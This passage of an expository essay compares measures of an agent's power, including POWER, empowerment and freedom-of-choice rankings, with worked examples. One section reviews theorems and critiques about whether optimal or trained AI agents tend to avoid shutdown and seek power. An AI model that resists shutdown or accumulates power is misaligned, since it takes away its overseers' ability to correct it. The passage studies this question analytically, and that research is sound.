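A goal might also concern the path an agent takes. Turner and Tadepalli's definition allows for this, since an outcome can be a state, a whole trajectory or an item received. Suppose a panel has two lamps, both off, and each lamp has a button that switches it on or off. The robot presses one button a minute for four minutes. If it presses the left button first, the left lamp comes on and the panel jams, so later presses do nothing. If it presses the right button first, the panel keeps working. The table shows how many outcomes each first press leaves open, and how often a reshuffling favours keeping the panel working if all the rewards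 differ.

| What the goals are about | Outcomes after jamming the panel | Outcomes with the panel working | Share of reshufflings that favour the working panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamps at the end | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Everything the lamps do | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Every button the robot presses | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

If the panel works, the lamps end up either both on or both off, because the robot makes an even number of presses. They can get there in eight ways, because the robot chooses between two buttons three more times. A goal about the sequence of lamp states therefore gives a much stronger reason to keep the panel working than a goal about their final state. But if goals are about the sequence of presses, the robot has no such reason, because it can still press the buttons when the panel is jammed.

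A critic writing as ofer used a similar case against POWER, and Turner quotes the objection in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. In this case, a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state description includes the blog, each sequence of actions leads to a different state. The same number of futures then branch off wherever the student is, and with independent and identically distributed rewards every state has the same POWER. Including the blog therefore removes all the differences that POWER should measure.

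Turner's reply, which also appears in *MDPs are not subjective*, is that the agent's design determines the list of states. A program that learns to play Pac-Man has definite inputs, such as the image on the screen, and definite outputs, such as a number for each move. If someone suggests that being caught by the red ghost is really "5 googolplex" different states, we can check whether the program's inputs differ between them. They don't, so any reward function over those inputs must give all of these states the same reward. Turner accepts that if the inputs did differ, most reward functions would favour dying immediately.

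Turner's rule seems right for predicting what a particular program's optimal policies would tend to do, but it is less helpful for measuring how much power the program has. Suppose one robot has a colour camera and another has a sensor that registers only whether the crate is painted. Under the rule, the first scores 3/4 in the paint room and the second scores 1/2, although both can leave the crate in any of the three colours and its owners will see which colour it is. An engineer determined how finely the outcomes are divided by choosing the sensor, probably for unrelated reasons.

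### What the theorems show about real agents

Thorstad raises his doubts about renaming and about Dreamland, his large network of sheep-counting states, as part of a broader argument that these theorems don't show that AI systems threaten humanity. One of his complaints is that the theorems support the wrong premise. They suggest that an agent will resist being switched off, which matters if it is already trying to disempower people, but they don't show that it will try to disempower them. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad replies that an agent that wants to keep its options open might lose some by disempowering humans, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

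He also observes that POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent could seek POWER to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. We can't conclude that its success would be a catastrophe until we know more about what it wants.

His objection about the old lady he would not rob applies to shutdown too. If an agent values being shut down above everything else, most reshufflings of its values favour avoiding shutdown, but this matters only if the agent could easily have had those other values. We can't determine whether it could from Turner and colleagues' model, which includes neither training nor the learning of values.

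Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and they note that designers usually try to write good reward functions. The best reply to the rest is to include training in the model. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent has learned one of them. They prove that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it must choose whether to shut down in a new situation.

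This narrows the disagreement to how much training tells us about an agent's goals in situations that training did not cover. Two goals can fit the same training rewards and differ everywhere else, so there are still goals to count after training. Thorstad expects capable systems with broad training to misgeneralise less, much as people do. If he is right, far fewer of the counted goals are plausible. Either way, calling something "likely" assumes some weighting of the goals that fit the training data.

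Turner and Tadepalli suggest another reply. They permute the settings of a training process rather than the values of a finished agent, and designers do choose between such settings. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would give an agent different internal goals. If so, what would have happened under another setting is a practical question. But designers do not choose at random, so a result that holds for most settings is not necessarily probable.

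Thorstad's objection has less force if we want to measure power without predicting whether anyone will seek it. Someone who would never rob an old lady may still be able to. We can ask what an agent could do if it had a certain goal without asking how it might have acquired that goal. But then it isn't obvious what the goal distribution represents. If the weights don't represent how likely the agent is to have each goal, they must represent how much each ability counts towards its power, and choosing those weights for the alarm and the crate's colour looks like a judgement about what matters.

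### POWER in gridworlds

In 2022 Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, published experiments that calculated POWER in gridworlds, simple environments made of square cells. On each turn, the agent could stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one. Harris drew an independent reward between 0 and 1 for every cell, found the best policy for those rewards, and repeated the process to get an average.

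On a three-by-three grid, the agent had the most POWER in the centre, where every cell was within two steps, compared with up to four from a corner. In a maze, a short-sighted agent had the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and the least at dead ends. All junctions scored about the same, wherever they were.

We can calculate this pattern by hand for a short-sighted agent. When γ is close to zero, only the next step matters, so a cell with n available next positions scores about n/(n + 1). On the small grid, this formula gives 3/4 for a corner, 4/5 for the middle of an edge and 5/6 for the centre. In the maze, it gives 2/3 for a dead end, 3/4 for a corridor and 4/5 for a junction of three passages.

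Harris then varied γ from 0.01 to 0.99. As the agent became more far-sighted, POWER concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze. A junction from which the agent might need ten or more steps to reach its favourite cell lost POWER relative to one from which it never needed more than seven. Harris found the same shift on an irregular grid of 220 cells. So the ranking of positions by POWER depends on how far ahead the agent looks as well as on its possible goals.

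The concentration is relative, though, and the absolute differences in POWER can be small. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells can therefore differ by no more than 0.01. On the small grid, every cell's POWER approaches 9/10 as γ approaches 1, because a patient agent loses little reward by walking to the best of the nine cells. The colour scale in Harris's animation runs from the lowest to the highest value in each frame, so a small difference can look as striking as a large one.

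These experiments support the claim that POWER matches our intuitions about having options, at least in grids where each cell counts as one possible goal. They don't test other goals, because the rewards for the cells were always independent and uniform. We can work out one other case ourselves, in which we describe a dead end as ten separate spots and let the agent move between any two of them in one step. A short-sighted agent there has eleven available positions, counting the corridor, so its POWER is about 11/12, which is higher than at any junction in the maze.

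Harris also studied two agents, one representing a human and the other a more capable AI. When their goals were unrelated, the agents tended to compete for the same useful positions. They competed less when Harris made their goals similar. A goal distribution for two agents covers pairs of goals, so treating the goals as unrelated is another choice, and it affects whether the agents appear to threaten each other.

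A reader asked Harris why we should average over goals. A machine that was superhuman at making paperclips and hopeless at everything else would be powerful in the ordinary sense, yet it would do badly on most of the goals in the average. Harris replied that such a machine would probably first gather resources useful for many goals, such as computing hardware, and only later spend them on paperclips. That may well be true of a machine that could have used the hardware for other purposes, but the reader's machine could not. If it scores 1 on one goal in a thousand and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.001, a tenth of the average of a machine that scores 0.01 on every goal.

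## Does empowerment avoid the choice by leaving goals out?

Unlike POWER, empowerment needs no goal distribution, because its formula contains no goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *Empowerment* as a single measure of several things that living creatures seem to seek. A bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher status in its group, and a person with more money. Each of these gives a wider choice of what to do next. Klyubin et al. compare this to mobility in the board game Othello, the number of moves open to a player, which good players try to keep high.

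### From actions to bits

Simply counting actions is misleading when several actions have the same effect, or when one action has several possible effects. Klyubin and colleagues therefore count only the differences between actions that show up later in a sensor reading. The calculation has four steps:

1. List every sequence of n actions the agent could take.
2. For each sequence, work out the probability of each possible sensor reading n steps later.
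3. Assign a probability to each sequence, and calculate how many bits of information the reading carries, on average, about which sequence the agent took.
4. Find the probabilities in step 3 that make this number as large as possible.

In symbols, with A for the sequence and S for the reading, empowerment is

max over p(A) of [H(S) − H(S | A)].

H(S) is the entropy of the reading, −Σ p log₂ p. It measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about the reading before we know the sequence. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the sequence. We use the probabilities in step 3 only to score the position, and the agent doesn't have to act on them.

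If every sequence has a certain result, knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is largest when all the reachable readings are equally likely. The score is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of readings the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in a survey also called *Empowerment*. The paint room therefore has an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the alarm room has 1 bit, and waiting has 0. If we merge the three colours, the paint room's score falls to 0 and the other scores stay the same.

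POWER with independent and uniform rewards gave the same two rankings as empowerment because, when outcomes are certain and permanent, both measures depend only on the number of outcomes. In such cases, leaving goals out gives the same ranking as drawing a separate reward for every outcome on the list.

Empowerment has label neutrality. Swapping "red" and "alarm on" changes the order in which we add up the terms of the entropy, but not their sum. Empowerment is also neutral about how finely we divide actions. If the robot can spray red with either arm and the sensor registers only the colour, the second arm adds nothing to the score. But the score does depend on how finely we divide outcomes, which is why merging the colours changed it.

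### Choosing the sensor

To count different results, we need to decide when two results are different. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or the right hand. The book ends up open at the same place, but the reader sees and feels a different hand move. They judge an agent's actions only by what the agent itself perceives. By this rule, even if a surgeon can watch you fire a neuron in your brain, you have no control over that neuron unless you perceive the result.

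The rule makes sense for explaining how an animal chooses what to do, since an animal can't respond to what it doesn't perceive. But it is less suitable for measuring an agent's power over other people, who may feel effects that the agent's sensors don't detect. Klyubin and colleagues also note that any function of later events, such as the whole series of readings or the agent's memory, could replace the single reading.

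For the robot, the choice of sensor can put either room first:

| What the sensor registers | Paint room | Alarm room | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six outcomes | 1.58 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Only the crate's colour | 1.58 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Only whether the alarm is on | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

Salge and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the same dependence. An agent moves around a grid with a box in the middle that it can push. If the sensor registers only the agent's own position, every cell has the same empowerment over five steps. If the sensor also registers where the box is, cells near the box score highest, even though the agent can do the same things in both versions. If the box is too heavy to push, cells near it score lowest whether or not the sensor registers it, because the box gets in the agent's way.

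They suggest using this dependence deliberately. An engineer who wants an agent to concentrate on moving around could calculate its empowerment from a location sensor alone. The choice of sensor would then partly direct the agent's behavior, as a goal usually does.

The choice of sensor may also affect how groups behave. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, 125 simulated agents that each maximised their own empowerment split into two bands heading in opposite directions. In earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, agents that maximised the number of different scenes they might see formed a flock heading in one direction. The two models differ in other ways, so the sensor may not explain all of the difference in behaviour.

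*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, limits how much a change of sensor can alter the score at any one position. The scores from two sensors can differ by at most the largest uncertainty that a reading from one can leave about a reading from the other. For example, knowing only that someone painted the crate leaves up to 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the colour, and merging the colours lowers the paint room's score by exactly that much. Csaky warns that a small difference at one position doesn't make two scores interchangeable. The alarm room scores 1 bit whether or not we merge the colours, yet merging them changes which room ranks first. Swapping one sensor for another is safe only if the difference is small for every option the agent has.

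### How far ahead, and with what feedback?

The number of steps n, called the horizon, also affects the ranking. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a small room with walls just beyond the neighbouring cells scores the same as an agent in an open field. In a 100-cell maze that Salge and colleagues discuss, empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so the agent can reach about 11 cells from the worst position and 46 from the best. If the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach every cell from every other, all positions score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the measure no longer ranks them.

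A very detailed sensor has a similar effect. If it records every action the agent has taken, each sequence of actions gives a different reading, so an agent with five possible actions scores n × log₂ 5 over n steps, wherever it is. The student's unread blog had the same effect on POWER. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that knows everything and can do anything has no reason to prefer one position to another. They leave open what level of power and resolution is right.

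Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, makes these choices explicit by writing empowerment as a function of the starting state, the horizon and an "output lens", his name for the sensor. In a small simulated world, he found that switching on one feature left empowerment over one step unchanged but raised it over longer horizons. When an outside schedule controlled events, a model that wrongly treated the schedule as the agent's choice gave an empowerment of 1 bit, and the correct model gave 0. Tsiokos thinks we must specify the lens and the horizon to say what kind of agent we are describing, so he doesn't consider them arbitrary. That may be right, but two people who describe the agent differently can still get different rankings.

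We also have to decide whether the agent can react to what happens along the way. Most calculations are open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In a closed-loop calculation, later actions can depend on earlier observations. Suppose a coin toss sets a lamp on or off, a robot can then press a switch that reverses it, and the sensor reads the lamp's final state. If the robot must decide before the toss, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whether or not the robot presses the switch, so the robot's empowerment is 0. If the robot can look at the lamp first, it can always get the state it wants, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most situations, but they based most of their examples on open-loop calculations.

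### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment partly because empowerment is measured over a fixed number of steps, n. They object that the choice of n is arbitrary and ignores how much the agent discounts the future. They also give a case in which empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as n grows. For example, suppose a ferry shuttles between one harbour and any of four islands. Starting from the harbour, its captain has 2 bits of empowerment over any odd number of trips and 0 over any even number. POWER includes every trip but gives later ones less weight, and it converges as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

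In another of their cases, two positions have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one gives more control. Suppose a traveller chooses between two trains and then stays at one of two hotels. In one town, each train stops at its own hotel. In the other, she can walk to either hotel from either train. Her empowerment in both towns is 1 bit over the train and 1 bit over the hotel, but only the second town lets her always combine the faster train with the cheaper hotel. POWER is higher in the second town for most goal distributions.

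Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment could be adapted to handle such cases, perhaps by letting the sensor record the whole journey. The traveller would then have 1 bit in the first town, where two journeys are possible, and 2 bits in the second, where four are. POWER also has a problem with the horizon. Unless we know the agent's own discount factor, we have to choose γ, and in Harris's mazes this choice also changed the ranking.

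The two measures can also rank the rooms differently when control is unreliable. Suppose the robot's paint sprayer produces the colour the robot chose 85 percent of the time and otherwise one of the other two at random. With independent and uniform rewards, the paint room's POWER falls from 0.75 to 0.69, still above the alarm room's 0.67. Its empowerment falls from 1.58 bits to 0.83, below the alarm room's 1 bit. The rankings are opposite whenever the sprayer's reliability is between about 78 and 90 percent. Errors reduce POWER in proportion to how often they occur. Empowerment falls more steeply at first, because even rare errors mean that the crate's colour no longer shows for certain which colour the robot chose.

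The painting machine's veto control, which rules out one colour, has an empowerment of 0.58 bits, and its boost control, which raises one colour's probability to 3/5, has 0.21 bits. Empowerment therefore ranks the veto higher, although hard-to-please agents do better with the boost. Leaving goals out of the formula doesn't avoid Tarsney's impossibility result, which applies to every complete ranking.

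### Metres and degrees

Many things an agent controls vary continuously, so someone has to decide how small a difference counts. Suppose one position lets an agent place a crate anywhere along an 8-metre track, and another lets it set a room's temperature anywhere within a range of 2 degrees. We can divide each range by the smallest difference that counts and take the logarithm:

| Smallest difference that counts | Crate | Temperature |
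|---|---|---|
| 1 metre, 0.1 degree | log₂ 8 = 3 bits | log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits |
| 0.1 metre, 1 degree | log₂ 80 = 6.32 bits | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |

Controlling the temperature is worth more in the first row, and controlling the crate is worth more in the second, even though the agent can do the same things in both.

Counting every difference, however small, doesn't avoid the problem. Daubt and Redder (2026) explain in *C-STEP* that empowerment is then infinite at every position, because an agent with perfectly precise control could encode unlimited information in the crate's exact location. They show that if we add a little noise, the same at every position, the score becomes the logarithm of the volume of the set of states the agent can reach, minus a constant that depends on the noise. "Volume" means length in one dimension and area in two.

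With this formula, many changes of units leave the ranking of positions unchanged. Suppose an agent can put a crate anywhere in some region of a floor, and we switch from metres to centimetres but keep the noise at the same small number of units. Every area becomes 10,000 times larger, so every position gains the same log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. More generally, a linear change of units multiplies all volumes by the same factor, even if it stretches one direction more than another. For the ranking to stay the same, though, the noise must be very small and every position must give the agent some control in every dimension we measure.

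The crate and the temperature don't meet the last condition. One position gives control over distance and the other over temperature, so switching from metres to centimetres raises only the first position's score. If both dimensions are measured together, the agent can reach only a line from either position, and both lines have zero area.

Switching to a non-linear scale can reverse the ranking of two agents even in one dimension. Suppose one agent can set a loudspeaker's power anywhere from 1 to 10 milliwatts and another can set it from 100 to 150. The second agent has the larger range in power, 50 milliwatts against 9. But on the decibel scale, which is logarithmic, the first agent has the larger range, 10 decibels against less than 2.

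The ranking can also change if the noise is not very small. Suppose one agent can put a crate anywhere on a strip of floor 8 metres long and 0.1 metres wide, and another can put it anywhere in a 1-metre square. The square has more distinguishable places if the noise hides differences smaller than 0.1 metres (100 against the strip's 80), but the strip has more if the noise hides differences smaller than a metre (eight against one).

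Engineers can often settle these questions by asking what the measure is for. Daubt and Redder wanted a simulated drone to avoid collisions, so they used their measure to reward it for keeping a large collision-free region within reach. They measured the region by the drone's final position and suggested setting the horizon to the time it needs to stop from full speed. On 100 test maps, the drone reached its target 82 percent of the time without this reward and 99 percent with the most cautious version of it. They had good reasons for choosing position as the sensor and stopping time as the horizon because they already knew they wanted to prevent collisions.

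### Can physics set the resolution?

One might reply that nobody needs to choose a resolution because the physical world already has one. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) want to compare how efficiently machines turn energy into control. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, they observe that heat and imperfect sensors blur every real measurement. This noise keeps empowerment finite. It also rules out distinctions that a theorist has made up, much as Turner's appeal to Pac-Man's inputs does for POWER.

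But the noise depends on the measuring instrument. If the agent measures the crate's position to the nearest millimetre and the temperature to the nearest hundredth of a degree, the crate counts for 12.97 bits and the temperature for 7.64. With a thermometer a hundred times more precise, the temperature counts for 14.29 bits and ranks first, even though the agent's heater and the range of temperatures that people in the room might experience are the same as before.

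Suppose instead that we ignore the agent's instruments and measure the state of the world as precisely as physics allows. Then nearly every action makes some difference, if only by warming a motor slightly, and the score approaches a count of the agent's possible action sequences. This brings back the Tragedy of the Greek Gods. Less precise measurements can still give strange results. If differences of a thousandth of a millimetre count, control of the crate's position is worth almost 23 bits, while control of the fire alarm is worth 1 bit.

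Takahashi and Hayashi ask researchers to report the noise model, resolution and horizon, and to keep them fixed when comparing systems. They describe the resulting numbers as relative to a benchmark rather than universal, and they don't claim that physics removes the choice. They also distinguish empowerment over an agent's observations from empowerment over the full state of the environment, and physics doesn't determine which to use.

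### Nine bits and no way to reach any goal

Klyubin and colleagues noticed in 2005 that empowerment includes control that may be useless. An agent that lives in total darkness gains nothing from having eyes. But if it can produce a flash that its eyes can see, losing either the eyes or the flash would lower its empowerment, whether or not flashing helps it in any other way.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how much this can matter when an assistant uses empowerment to measure a person's power. They compare empowerment with Heitzig and Potham's measure, which scores how likely a person would be to attain each goal in a goal family. To connect the two, they define goal revelation, the number of bits that an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that

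a floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actual actions ≤ empowerment.

For the first inequality, suppose that no course of events can satisfy two goals at once. If people usually attain their goals, an observer can usually identify someone's goal by seeing which one came true. Fano's inequality turns the observer's success rate into a lower bound on goal revelation, measured in bits. For example, if there are two equally likely goals and a person attains either with probability 0.9, goal revelation is at least 0.53 bits.

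The second inequality holds because a goal can affect events only through the person's actions, so events can't carry more information about the goal than about the actions. The third holds because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of acting, including the way the person actually acts. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a broad version of empowerment that allows feedback and counts the whole course of events.

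So if a person can attain each of four goals for certain, their empowerment must be at least 2 bits. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, suppose a person wants to enter one of four rooms within three steps, and there is also a board with seven switches. The assistant can either make the switches work and keep the doors shut, or open the doors and freeze the switches.

If the switches work, the person can flip one switch or do nothing at each of the three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits, but the person can't enter any room. If the doors open, the person can enter one of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or enter none, which gives 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits, and the person can attain every goal. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches. Adding switches or steps makes the difference in scores as large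 as we like.

We can also calculate the scores for two other sensors:

| What the assistant lets the person do | Everything that happens | Final state of the rooms and switches | Final room only | Goals the person can attain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip switches | 9 bits | 6 bits | 0 | None |
| Enter rooms | 3.70 bits | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | All four |

Reading only the final state lowers both scores but leaves the switches ahead. A sensor that registers only the room gives the ranking we want, but we would choose that sensor only if we knew that the person cares about rooms. If the person wanted to make a pattern on the board, that sensor would give the wrong ranking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers depend on the goal family in the same way, and that they didn't consider goals outside it.

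Csaky describes similar cases, in which an agent gains control over an irrelevant variable while the information it needs stays hidden. He proposes counting control over a variable only if changing it would affect the task's reward or help the agent learn about its target. This excludes irrelevant variables, but someone has to supply the reward or the target.

Goal revelation has a different weakness, in that it can be high even when a person never gets what they want. Suppose there are two buttons, each of which brings about a different one of two goals with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone secretly swaps the wires, each button brings about the other goal. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out which goal the person wanted, so goal revelation remains 0.9 bits, but a person who presses the usual button never gets that goal.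 Empowerment doesn't change either, because the swap only relabels the outcomes. Label neutrality, which seemed harmless when we were comparing rooms, gives a working control panel and a miswired one the same score on both measures.

This result depends on the person continuing to press the usual button. If they discovered the swap, they could press the other one and do as well as before. Attainable utility, which assumes the best possible policy, doesn't change after the swap either. Heitzig and Potham's measure does change, because they calculate the chance of success from a model of how the person actually behaves.

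Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in less contrived cases by simulating 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal. Across the 50,000 states, empowerment averaged 0.585 bits and goal revelation 0.497. The same state scored highest on both measures in 57.8 percent of environments.

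Two unrelated scores would agree on the best of 50 states only 2 percent of the time, so this agreement is above chance, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues liken it to a coin flip. When the two scores picked different states, they were often close. On average, the state with the most goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment. The two rankings agreed less in environments with more actions and outcomes.

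Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that these environments made agreement easier. Every outcome was somebody's possible goal, so there were no useless switches, and no one had swapped the wires. Empowerment tracked goal revelation fairly well because the sensor registered exactly the outcomes that the goals were about.

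## What did economists and philosophers find when they tried to measure freedom of choice?

Economists and philosophers who tried to measure people's freedom ran into many of the same problems as the designers of POWER and empowerment. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote, 2021) describes two approaches. Economists usually start from axioms, which are conditions that a sensible ranking of menus should meet, and work out which rankings meet them. Some philosophers instead look for a quantity in the world that makes one person freer than another, such as the number of actions that nobody prevents a person from taking.

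### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) took the economists' approach in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. An opportunity set is a menu from which a person can choose one option. Suppose each menu lists the ways someone can get to work. The three axioms are:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom. Someone who can only take the train is as free as someone who can only take the bus.
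- Strict monotonicity: two options offer more freedom than either one alone, so {train, bus} ranks above {train}.
- Independence: if we add the same new option to two menus, their ranking doesn't change. If {train, bus} ranks above {bicycle}, then {train, bus, car} ranks above {bicycle, car}.

Pattanaik and Xu prove that only one consistent ranking meets all three axioms, though each axiom sounds harmless. That ranking orders menus by the number of options on them, a rule they call a "naive principle".

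The proof starts with single-option menus. By the first axiom, {train} and {bicycle} tie. By independence, they still tie if we add the bus to both, so {train, bus} ties with {bicycle, bus}. {bus} and {car} also tie, so adding the bicycle to both shows that {bicycle, bus} ties with {bicycle, car}. Therefore {train, bus} ties with {bicycle, car}, although they have no option in common. Similar swaps show that any two menus of the same size tie.

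To compare menus of different sizes, we start from the second axiom, which ranks {train, bus} above {train}. Adding the bicycle to both preserves the ranking, so {train, bus, bicycle} ranks above {train, bicycle}. Since menus of the same size tie, every menu of three then ranks above every menu of two, and we can repeat this step for larger menus.

The axioms don't refer to goals, but applying them requires a list of options. For the robot with the key, counting options again ranks the paint room higher if the three colours are listed separately, and the alarm room higher if they are listed as one option.

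### A red car and a blue car

The standard objection to counting starts from the first axiom, which implies that {train} and {red car} offer equal freedom. If we add a blue car to both, independence implies that {train, blue car} offers no more freedom than {red car, blue car}. This seems wrong, because the second menu offers hardly any choice about how to travel. Independence looks like the axiom to give up, since the blue car nearly duplicates the red car but not the train.

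The economist Amartya Sen objects that counting also ignores how good the options are. Someone who must choose between three options she considers bad, awful and gruesome gets the same score as someone choosing between three excellent ones. Pattanaik and Xu responded to this kind of objection in later work. On their account, as Cote explains, an option adds no freedom if no reasonable person could prefer it to what the menu already offers. If someone can already take the train, being able to crawl to work along a motorway wouldn't make her any freer. But we then have to decide which preferences are reasonable, much as we have to decide which goals to include in an average of attainable utility.

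Nehring and Puppe's *Diversity* describes another proposal by Pattanaik and Xu, for dealing with similar options. We divide the menu into as few groups as possible, with all the options in each group similar to each other, and count the groups. A train, a red car and a blue car make two groups. If we consider the three colours of paint similar but the two states of the alarm different, the paint room scores 1 and the alarm room scores 2. This is the same ranking we got by merging the colours, but now it depends on which pairs of options we list as similar.

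Nehring and Puppe object that this method doesn't allow for degrees of similarity between options. One could instead say that a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the nearest option already on the menu. Cote reports a proof by Martin van Hees that no consistent ranking can follow this rule if there are at least four options.

A lamp with four evenly spaced brightness settings, numbered 1 to 4, shows the problem. If the menu is {1, 3}, settings 2 and 4 are each one step from the nearest option, so {1, 2, 3} ties with {1, 3, 4}. If the menu is {2, 3}, settings 1 and 4 are each one step away, so {1, 2, 3} ties with {2, 3, 4}. But if the menu is {3, 4}, setting 1 is two steps away and setting 2 only one, so {1, 3, 4} ranks above {2, 3, 4}. This is a contradiction, because {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4} can't both tie with {1, 2, 3} if one ranks above the other.

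### Counting every property equally

Perhaps we could avoid deciding which similarities matter by counting them all equally. An event is any set of outcomes, such as "the crate is red or the alarm is on". The robot can bring about an event if it can reach at least one outcome in it. With six outcomes there are 2⁶ = 64 events, counting the empty one, and we can score each choice by the share of events the robot can bring about.

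Each outcome is missing from exactly half of the events. If the robot can reach m outcomes for certain, a fraction 2⁻ᵐ of the events contain none of them, so the robot can bring about the remaining 1 − 2⁻ᵐ.

| Choice | Outcomes within reach | Events the robot can bring about | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint room | 3 | 56 of 64 | 7/8 |
| Alarm room | 2 | 48 of 64 | 3/4 |
| Waiting | 1 | 32 of 64 | 1/2 |

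The share depends only on m, so this is another way of counting outcomes. Merging the colours leaves 16 events. The robot can bring about 8 of them from the paint room, 12 from the alarm room and 8 by waiting. Tarsney's score averages the highest probability that an agent can give to each event. It reduces to the same formula when the robot can reach outcomes with certainty.

The method fails because equal counting removes the similarities that the method was supposed to take into account. If we treat every event as a property, red and green share 16 properties, since 16 of the 64 events contain both. But red and "alarm on" also share 16, as do all other pairs, so no two outcomes are more alike than any other two.

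This is the ugly duckling theorem, which Satosi Watanabe derived in 1969. Its name comes from Hans Christian Andersen's story about a young swan that grows up among ducks. If we count every possible property equally, a duckling has as much in common with a swan as two swans have with each other. We can still say that two swans are more alike, but only by giving some properties more weight than others. The objection about the cars likewise gives "is a car" more weight than "is either a red car or a train".

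Whether a property seems to join two unrelated things with an "or" can depend on the language we start with, so seeming to do so doesn't show that the second of these isn't a real property. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) groups Watanabe's theorem with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined an emerald as "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. "Grue" is an artificial combination if we start with "green" and "blue", but if we start with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", we need a date to define "green". Logic alone doesn't determine which words to start with, although we may have excellent scientific or practical reasons for choosing "green".

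### Weighing attributes

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, let the weights differ. They are mainly interested in biodiversity, but their theory works for any set of objects or options. An attribute is a property that one or more of the options have. We give each attribute A a weight λ(A), which is zero or more, and the value of a set S is

v(S) = the sum of λ(A) over every attribute A that at least one member of S has.

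An attribute counts only once, however many options have it. For example, whales and rhinos are both mammals. If they share no other attribute that we give weight to, the value of the two species together is the sum of their separate values minus the weight of "mammal". For a whale and a shark, we subtract nothing unless we also give weight to living in the ocean.

This explains why a second car adds little to a menu, but only for some weights. Suppose a traveller cares mostly about vehicle type, while a film director needs vehicles of different colours for a scene. They compare a menu of a red car and a blue car with one of a blue car and a blue train.

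| | Traveller's weights | Director's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Is a car | 1 | 0.1 |
| Is a train | 1 | 0.1 |
| Is red | 0.1 | 1 |
| Is blue | 0.1 | 1 |
| Value of {red car, blue car} | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Value of {blue car, blue train} | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The traveller's weights rank the second menu higher, while the director's weights rank the first higher. Each vehicle on its own is worth 1.1 under both sets of weights, and two vehicles are always worth more than one, so Pattanaik and Xu's first two axioms hold. Only independence fails, because the red car and the blue train tie for the traveller, but adding the blue car to each breaks the tie.

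We can use the same theory to replace the robot's two descriptions with a single number, w. Suppose each colour is worth 1, of which w comes from "the crate is painted", which all three colours share, and 1 − w belongs to that colour alone. The shared part counts only once, so the paint room is worth 3(1 − w) + w = 3 − 2w. If the two alarm outcomes are also worth 1 each and share nothing, the alarm room is worth 2, so the paint room ranks first only if w is below 1/2. Setting w to 0 counts the colours separately, and setting it to 1 merges them.

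Once we have chosen the weights, a finer description doesn't change the result. If we distinguish light red from dark red but give the difference no weight, the paint room's value stays the same. This was also true of average attainable utility once we fixed the goals, and the two measures are closely related. We can treat each attribute as a goal that has value 1 if the final outcome has the attribute and 0 otherwise. If the agent can bring about any outcome it chooses from S with certainty, its attainable utility for that goal is 1 when some outcome in S has the attribute. So v(S) is a weighted sum of attainable utilities, and the attribute weights correspond to the goal distribution. Nehring and Puppe likewise note that their theory can describe the value of keeping options open.

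Choosing a separate weight for every attribute would be a lot of work, since even six outcomes have 63 possible attributes. Nehring and Puppe therefore look for patterns that let us ignore most attributes. Biological categories form a hierarchy, in which every mammal is also a vertebrate. Quantities such as body weight lie along a line, so "weighs between 3 and 5 kilograms" is a plausible attribute but "weighs an odd number of grams" is not. If "mammal" and "lives in the ocean" are both relevant, they expect "is a mammal and lives in the ocean" to be relevant too, but call "is a mammal or lives in the ocean" entirely artificial.

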